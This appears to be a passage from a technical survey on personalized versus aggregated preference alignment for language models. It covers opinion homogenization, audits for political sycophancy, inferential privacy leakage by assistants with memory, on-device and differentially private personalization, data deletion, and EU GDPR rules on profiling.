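Measuring small effects on beliefs takes a very large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.034 standard deviations between two policies, a study would need about 13,600 people per policy, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for their initial beliefs. For a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, about 120 per policy would be enough.

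### Does aggregation make opinion uniform?

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that filter bubbles are a manageable risk, while the harms of aggregation are certain. No way of combining preferences is neutral, and an averaged model suits an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, training on the average favours directness. The mismatch grows as more qualities are averaged. If 60% of users hold the majority preference on each of three unrelated qualities, only 22% hold it on all three.

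Gârbacea argues that critics who fear manipulation by personalized models overlook that aggregation also influences people, by making them more alike. The evidence cited includes *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which studied how people write with a model's help and found a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions after extensive use of language models. That figure describes the essays, not the writers' opinions, and the study didn't compare aggregated with personalized training. The other work cited, *Artificial Hivemind*, concerns how alike language models' open-ended answers are. Neither study shows that aggregation is the cause, since shared training data or instructions to avoid taking sides could have the same effect.

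The position paper's evidence for filter bubbles is also indirect. The paper cites Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, which predates chatbots built on large language models, and a simulation-based measure of how easily users can escape a filter bubble.

In principle, both concerns can be right at once. The table applies the entropy measure to the three kinds of answer about rent caps, with users evenly divided. A score of 0 means all answers are of one kind, and 1 means the three kinds are equally common.

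| Measure | Trained on the mean reward | Conditioned on the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Variety across all users' answers | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Variety within one user's answers | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Answers that include the opposing case | 89% | 5% |

Conditioning on the user makes answers more varied across the population but less varied for each user. Answers from a model optimized for the aggregate look uniform mainly because most of them are balanced and include both views. Counting these neutral answers as lost diversity, as in the charge of homogenization, overlooks the range of views within each answer.

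There is also a case for aggregation, which Gârbacea partly accepts. People need some common information to argue productively, and outsiders can audit one shared policy more easily than millions of personal ones. Personalization helps minorities without hurting anyone only if the policy identifies preferences correctly. But everyone receives the errors and political lean of a shared policy. In the ChatGPT study, answers given without a persona overlapped slightly more with the Democratic answers than with the Republican ones. Törnberg and colleagues also point out that pooling feedback does not settle whose preferences define the shared target.

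The position paper proposes letting style, tone and level of detail vary freely between users, requiring safeguards on value-laden topics and keeping factual accuracy the same for everyone. It also suggests maximizing users' satisfaction subject to a minimum diversity of views. In the rent-cap example, a bonus of 0.5 points for presenting both cases fairly would raise the conditioned policy's share of balanced answers from 5% to 88%. The scorer would have to check that the opposing case is serious, or the policy could earn the bonus with a perfunctory sentence.

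### One contested question under several contexts

An auditor can test a policy by asking it the same contested question with no user context, with a supporter's context and with an opponent's. Stated opinions and group labels need separate versions of the prompt. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies the two independently, because a model that adapts to a label alone must first infer the user's opinion from it.

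The auditor also has to check that the model picked up the user's views from the context. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulated user reveals their views over seven messages and then asks the test question. On political topics, the user ends by asking the model to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. If the model can't do this, identical answers to different users may only mean that it didn't pick up their views.

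Graders who can't see the context then score each answer in three ways.

| Score | Measurement | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated | Which items on a reference list of relevant facts appear | Supporters and opponents learn different facts |
| Views covered | Which of the main views appear with their reasons, as in the reward for Overton-style answers | The opposing view appears less often than the user's own |
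| Conclusion urged | −1 for against, 0 for none, 1 for in favour | The conclusion follows the user's side |

The auditor should compare which facts the answers include as well as how many, because two answers can each state four of eight relevant facts correctly and have none in common. If the assistant searches the web, the auditor should also compare the sources it chooses. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps the question and the available search results the same and changes only what the assistant remembers about the user's party or distrust of the media.

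The auditor needs repeated answers in each context to subtract ordinary variation. With 50 conversations per context, as in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, a single comparison on a yes-or-no measure can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more when the answers are evenly split. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of answers that include the opposing case takes about 200 conversations per context. The auditor should spread these over many questions, because repeating one question reveals little about the others.

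Testing whether a user's view narrows over time requires multiple sessions. The auditor can run scripted users through, say, 50 sessions with memory switched on, and ask the test questions after the first, tenth and last. Putting the questions to a copy of the assistant keeps the test out of the original's memory. The script must stay the same for every policy, or changes in the simulated user could be mistaken for changes in the policy. A second set of users should have equally long histories on unrelated subjects, to separate the effect of political context from that of a long memory.

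The auditor should also count the views each user has seen across all sessions. A policy that picks one of two sides at random for each answer and a policy that always picks the user's side both cover half the views in each answer. But after five answers, a user has a 94% chance of having seen both sides under the random policy, while under the other policy the user never sees the opposing side.

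Developers who train on their own users' feedback should repeat the test without user context after every update. If the model's conclusions drift towards the views of its current users, the feedback is changing the model for everyone, and switching off personalization won't reverse the change.

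## Counting the privacy cost

Personal data comes from raters, whose judgements go into training, and from users, whose context the policy may take as input after deployment. The table gives the minimum personal data each approach needs.

| Approach | Collected from raters | Stored about users | What an answer can reveal about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Anonymous comparisons | Nothing | Nothing beyond the request |
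| Mean reward | Comparisons linked by rater, or scores on a shared scale | Nothing | Nothing beyond the request |
| Minimum reward | Scores on a shared scale, with each rater's type | Nothing | Nothing beyond the request |
| Rater sampling with simulated raters | Linked judgements to build and test each type, and the types' shares | Nothing | Nothing beyond the request |
| Steerable policy | Judgements linked by rater or labelled by type | A setting, profile, code or group label | Any part of the context that shapes the answer |

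Comparisons are linked if the dataset shows which ones came from the same person. Unlinked comparisons can't determine how answers rank by mean reward, so a developer who wants that ranking from comparisons has to link them. A random number can replace the rater's name, but the rater's choices may still identify them. Twenty choices between two answers have about a million possible patterns, so a colleague who knows some of a rater's opinions might recognize their record and see their other choices.

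Simulated raters also require human data. Testing eight types with 400 held-out choices each takes 3,200 choices from people whose type the developer knows. For a rare type, fewer people supply the 400 choices, and each person is easier to identify. The developer can delete the human data after training, but then can't use it to correct or retest the simulated raters.

Even a policy that takes no user context receives requests, which can reveal a lot about the user. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi, 2026) tested this on 200 questions from people with known question histories. For each person, GPT-4.2 extracted one attribute from the history, such as occupation, religion or location, and made up plausible wrong values. Given only the question and an answer written without the history, GPT-4.2 then picked the right value from five options 55% of the time, compared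 with 20% for random guessing.

### How a tailored answer reveals a private fact

Personalization adds a leak of its own, because an answer shaped by a private fact can reveal the fact without stating it. Someone who sees the request $x$ and the answer $y$ can work out the probability that the user belongs to type $z$:

$$P(z\mid x,y)=\frac{p(z)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)}{\sum_{z'}p(z')\,\pi(y\mid x,z')}$$

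If the policy ignores the type, $\pi$ cancels and the answer reveals nothing new about it. In the summary example, the steerable policy writes long summaries almost only for type A, so a single long summary identifies the type. The policy also scores higher because its answers differ by type, which is the only way it can suit each type.

People often keep a medical condition private but rarely need to hide a preference for long summaries. Suppose one traveller in 20 has diabetes, and AI assistants ask hotels for a refrigerator and a low-sugar breakfast for 60% of travellers with diabetes and 1% of those without it. A travel coordinator who reads such a request can infer a 76% chance that the traveller has diabetes.

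*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak in 950 test cases. Each case combined an invented person's everyday memories, three records pointing to one sensitive attribute (such as pregnancy, a religion or financial distress) and a routine message about travel, meals or scheduling. An assistant drafted the person's reply. A separate model then read only the reply and guessed the person's private attributes.

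The researchers scored only tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records. They also subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the attribute when the assistant's memory didn't contain those records. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of five drafts named the attribute or let the guesser identify it on the first try.

| Model | Named | Inferred | Named, with privacy prompt | Inferred, with privacy prompt |
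|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

Inferential leakage was 16.8 percentage points higher than direct disclosure, averaged over all models and both prompts. The privacy prompt told the assistant to include only the personal details the recipient needed. On average, it reduced direct disclosure from 21.7% to 3.7%, but inferential leakage only from 37.9% to 21.2%. It hardly affected usefulness, since the share of replies that met all the user's necessary constraints fell by at most 2.3 points.

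Without the privacy prompt, raising GPT-6.1-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut direct disclosure from 18.1% to 4.9%, but inferential leakage only from 42.2% to 35.4%. With the privacy prompt, removing the attribute's name from the stored records did little to reduce leakage, which was 21.0% with the name and 20.6% without it, because details such as glucose monitors and insulin remained.

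These figures come from invented people, a model acting as the recipient and the worst of five drafts, so they don't show how often a single real email reveals private information about someone. Huang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having an assistant ask whether a room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication, and get the user's approval before sending anything revealing.

Many privacy tests cover only stated secrets. *PrivacyBench* (2025) counts a leak only when an assistant reveals part of a secret word for word. By that measure, assistants leaked secrets in 16.31% of conversations, and a privacy prompt reduced this to 5.43%. But the search step still retrieved secrets inappropriately more than 63% of the time, so privacy still depended on the model leaving them out of its responses.

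### Leaks that build up over time

Someone who reads each message before it goes out may still miss some of the private information it leaks. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell from Claude Opus 4.6's routine outputs whether its memory contained certain facts, such as a health condition or a financial event. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.319, while a language model that judged only by what was stated or implied in the text scored 0.058.

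*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies what an outsider, such as a service provider, can learn about a user from repeated dealings with their assistant. The outsider sees only the assistant's replies and visible actions, not the stored records. The score combines how many of the outsider's claims about the user are right with how much of the stored information they cover, and a perfect score is 1. The paper's method scored 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method. On three commercial memory services, with 20 stored facts each, it scored 0.500 against 0.180.

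Defences that checked one response at a time left much of the information recoverable. Stricter controls that tracked earlier requests protected users better but made the assistant less useful. Li and colleagues argue that a compressed or unreadable user model isn't private if it still influences visible choices. That argument should also apply to learned codes, although the memory systems in their main experiment stored text or graphs.

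Memory can also lead people to disclose more. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated users with 24 personal attributes who talked to a support assistant over many sessions. Memory improved the answers, but it also made it possible to infer more of the attributes from the accumulated record, and the gap widened with each session. The assistant often assumed a personal detail in its replies, and users confirmed it or didn't correct it, so the assistant's guesses entered the record as facts.

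When Kaneko and colleagues told the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes, leakage fell to about the level without memory, and the answers kept most of the improvement. Filtering or anonymizing what users said or what the system stored removed much of the improvement. The instruction worked better than the privacy prompt Huang and colleagues tested in *InferPriv*, but they measured what one reply revealed to a third party, whereas Kaneko and colleagues measured what the whole record revealed, including the user's own words.

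Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, argue that tests of a model alone miss privacy problems elsewhere in the system. A developer can train a model that memorizes nobody's data and then connect it to a calendar full of medical appointments. They recommend that auditors follow a user's data through retrieval, tools and storage over many sessions, and measure usefulness along with privacy.

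### Keeping the profile on the user's device

Salemi's method splits the work between a large model on the provider's server and a small one on the user's device. The server drafts ten tokens at a time from the request alone. The small model, which can read the user's profile, checks each token in turn. If it finds a token less than 5% as likely as its own first choice, it substitutes that choice and discards the rest of the draft. A filter replaces details such as phone numbers before any text goes back to the server, which then continues from the corrected text.

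| Models | No profile | Small model alone, with profile | Split method | Profile sent to server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.462 | 0.492 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.546 | 0.535 | 0.587 | 0.640 |

The scores measure how well answers covered the points each user wanted. Across three subject areas, the split method reached 90.3% to 95.7% of the score with full disclosure. These percentages overstate the method's benefit, because answers written without any profile reached about 85%. With Qwen, the split method kept 56% of the improvement that the profile made possible, and with Gemma it kept 43%.

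With the split method, GPT-4.2 correctly guessed the user's attribute from the server's text 58.5% of the time, 3.5 points more often than from the request and a generic answer. With 200 questions, the test can't reliably distinguish a leak this small from none. It also covered one question per user, so it doesn't measure how much the substituted words would reveal over a year. Salemi couldn't use the method with commercial models such as GPT and Gemini because their interfaces didn't allow a program to resume a partly written answer.

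Keeping the profile on the device protects it from the provider but not from the people who receive the answer. If the small model adds a low-sugar breakfast to a hotel request, the travel coordinator can infer that the user has diabetes.

### Learning from anonymous or scattered feedback

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, trained steerable policies without knowing which rater made which choice. They tested their method on simulated driving and robot control, not on language models. The method represents each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the preferred one's. It then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's choices determine how much weight each direction gets.

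In a simple reaching task, the method predicted 93.5% of choices correctly without rater identities and 93.0% with them. In the hardest kitchen task, where each user wanted the robot to do one of four jobs, it predicted 72.2% correctly without identities and 78.4% with them. But the robot did the right job 4.6% of the time without identities and 66.1% with them. A developer who checked only how well the reward model predicted choices would have missed most of the drop in the robot's performance.

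The anonymity also covers only the raters. To personalize anything, the system needs new users to make choices too, 30 in one of the tests, and has to link those choices to the user.

In federated training, each person's choices stay on their device, which computes an update to the model. A server then combines the updates. In principle, this could supply the links between a person's choices that a true mean needs, because those choices are all on one device. The updates can still reveal something about the data, so they need additional protection, such as noise.

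Learned codes are especially hard to train this way. According to *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), each device has few choices and often sees only one kind of preference, which makes posterior collapse likely. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) adds that existing federated methods often need a lot of computation and communication, and work poorly when people's preferences differ greatly, which is when a developer is most likely to want personalization.

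### Coarse types and deliberate noise

A developer can also store a coarse type instead of a detailed profile. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, this reduced accuracy only slightly on some subjects. If eight types are equally common among a million users, 125,000 people share each label. The label can still be sensitive, even though it doesn't identify anyone by itself. If 70% of a type's members share a religion, a person's type reveals a good deal about their religion.

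The device can protect the label further by sometimes reporting a wrong type. A standard way to measure this protection is differential privacy, which limits how much more likely any report is under one true type than under another. With three types, a limit of $e^{\varepsilon}$ allows the device to report the true type with probability

$$a=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+2}$$

and each of the other two with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+2)$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give more privacy. In the summary example, a policy that follows the report averages $(8a+1)/3$ points.

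| Limit $\varepsilon$ | True type reported | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 3.00 |
| 3 | 91% | 2.76 |
| 2 | 79% | 2.43 |
| 1 | 58% | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 1.54 |
| Best single policy | – | 1.33 |

Even strong noise leaves some of the benefit. But the device has to generate its noisy report once and reuse it, because someone who collected many fresh reports could average out the noise. Users whose report the noise made wrong then get the wrong kind of answer every time.

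### What deletion has to cover

A developer can delete a written profile by erasing a file. Deleting a learned code also requires deleting the choices or chats behind it, because the system can rebuild the code from them. Deletion must also cover the assistant's guesses about the user and any details that point to a deleted fact, such as insulin on a list of medical expenses.

A shared reward model trained on someone's choices is harder to correct. The direct remedy is retraining it without those choices, which is expensive if many people ask for this at different times. A developer who keeps personal weights separate from shared features can delete a person's weights immediately, but the features will still reflect that person's data until the next retraining.

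### EU law on profiling and inferred traits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling in Article 4(4) as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests or personal preferences. A system that works out a user's type from their chats fits this definition. Profiling is legal if the company has a lawful basis, such as consent, and collects no more data than it needs. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as rejecting a loan application. Choosing the length of a summary is unlikely to count.

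Article 9 sets stricter rules for data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things. Companies may process such data only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that this protection covers data that reveal such facts indirectly, such as the name of a person's partner, which could reveal their sexual orientation. In 2023, in a case about Meta's data collection (C-252/21), the Court held that the protection can apply even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company wasn't looking for it. A wrong guess about a user's religion may therefore fall under Article 9. Age and gender aren't on the list, though a guess about either is still personal data.

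The Court has also considered data in which codes replace names, such as a rater dataset that identifies raters by random numbers. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that after the ruling in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P), the same data can be personal for one organization and not for another. The rater dataset is personal data for a developer who can match the numbers to names, but it may not be for an outside researcher who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

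The EU is revising the GDPR, but the changes aren't law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they would keep the definition of personal data but add a provision on data in which codes replace names. They would also let companies use sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems in some cases, with safeguards. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on November 24 that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament adopted its own position.

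The most disputed proposal concerns the lawful basis for processing personal data for AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the privacy group noyb's view that the proposed Article 88bis would presume companies have a legitimate interest in this processing, so they wouldn't need consent. Noyb also argues that user IDs and similar codes would often fall outside the GDPR, although the Council says its text keeps the current definition of personal data. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, EU data protection authorities said in February that the law didn't need a new legitimate-interest basis for training AI.

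A separate set of amendments on AI has already passed, with adoption on June 29, 2026, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The political agreement behind them allows developers to process personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to the Society's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Developers often need such data to test a policy for stereotyping, because they can't compare how it treats population groups without some data on who belongs to them.

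Article 17 of the GDPR gives users a right to have their data erased. In October 2026, an adviser to the Court of Justice gave a non-binding opinion on a man who wanted the Catholic Church to remove him from a baptismal register. As Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin describe the case, the diocese had crossed out his details but left them readable. In the adviser's view, if the man is entitled to erasure, the diocese has to make the identifying details unreadable. By the same reasoning, marking a stored memory as inactive may not count as erasing it.

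### A worked account for summary length

Suppose a developer wants to give each user summaries of the length they prefer. The user could choose a length in the settings, the system could learn a code for the user's preferences from 20 of their choices between answers, or it could guess the user's population group from their name and dialect.

| | Stated setting | Learned code | Inferred group |
|---|---|---|---|
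| Collected | One choice among three lengths | 20 choices between answers | Name and past messages |
| Stored | The chosen length | The code, and perhaps the choices | The guess, and perhaps the messages |
| Revealed by the summary's length | The chosen length | The user's taste in length | A hint about the user's group |
| Correction | Change the setting | Make new choices | Find out about the guess, then contest it |
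| Deletion | Erase one value | Erase the code and the choices, and retrain any shared model that used them | Erase the guess and stop the system from making it again |
| Article 9 of the GDPR | Unlikely to apply | Applies if the choices or code reveal a protected trait | Applies if the group is ethnic or religious, for example |

In the summary example, people who use the setting get 3 points, and everyone else gets the best single policy's average of 1.33. If 40% of each type use the setting, the average is 2. With the extra data, a code that identifies the right type for 80% of users raises the average to 2.47 without anyone having to open a menu. The setting would match that only if 68% of users used it.

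If the inferred group predicts the right length for half of users, the average is 1.67. A setting that one user in five fills in would give the same average without the developer having to guess anyone's background.

The content of the 20 choices matters as much as their number. A code learned from choices between short and long summaries of recipes can capture little besides taste in length. Choices from the user's real conversations may also cover illness, money or politics, and the code can carry traces of these topics into every later answer. A developer who wants the code to capture only length preference can therefore use neutral texts for the comparisons, keep only the estimated preference and delete the choices.
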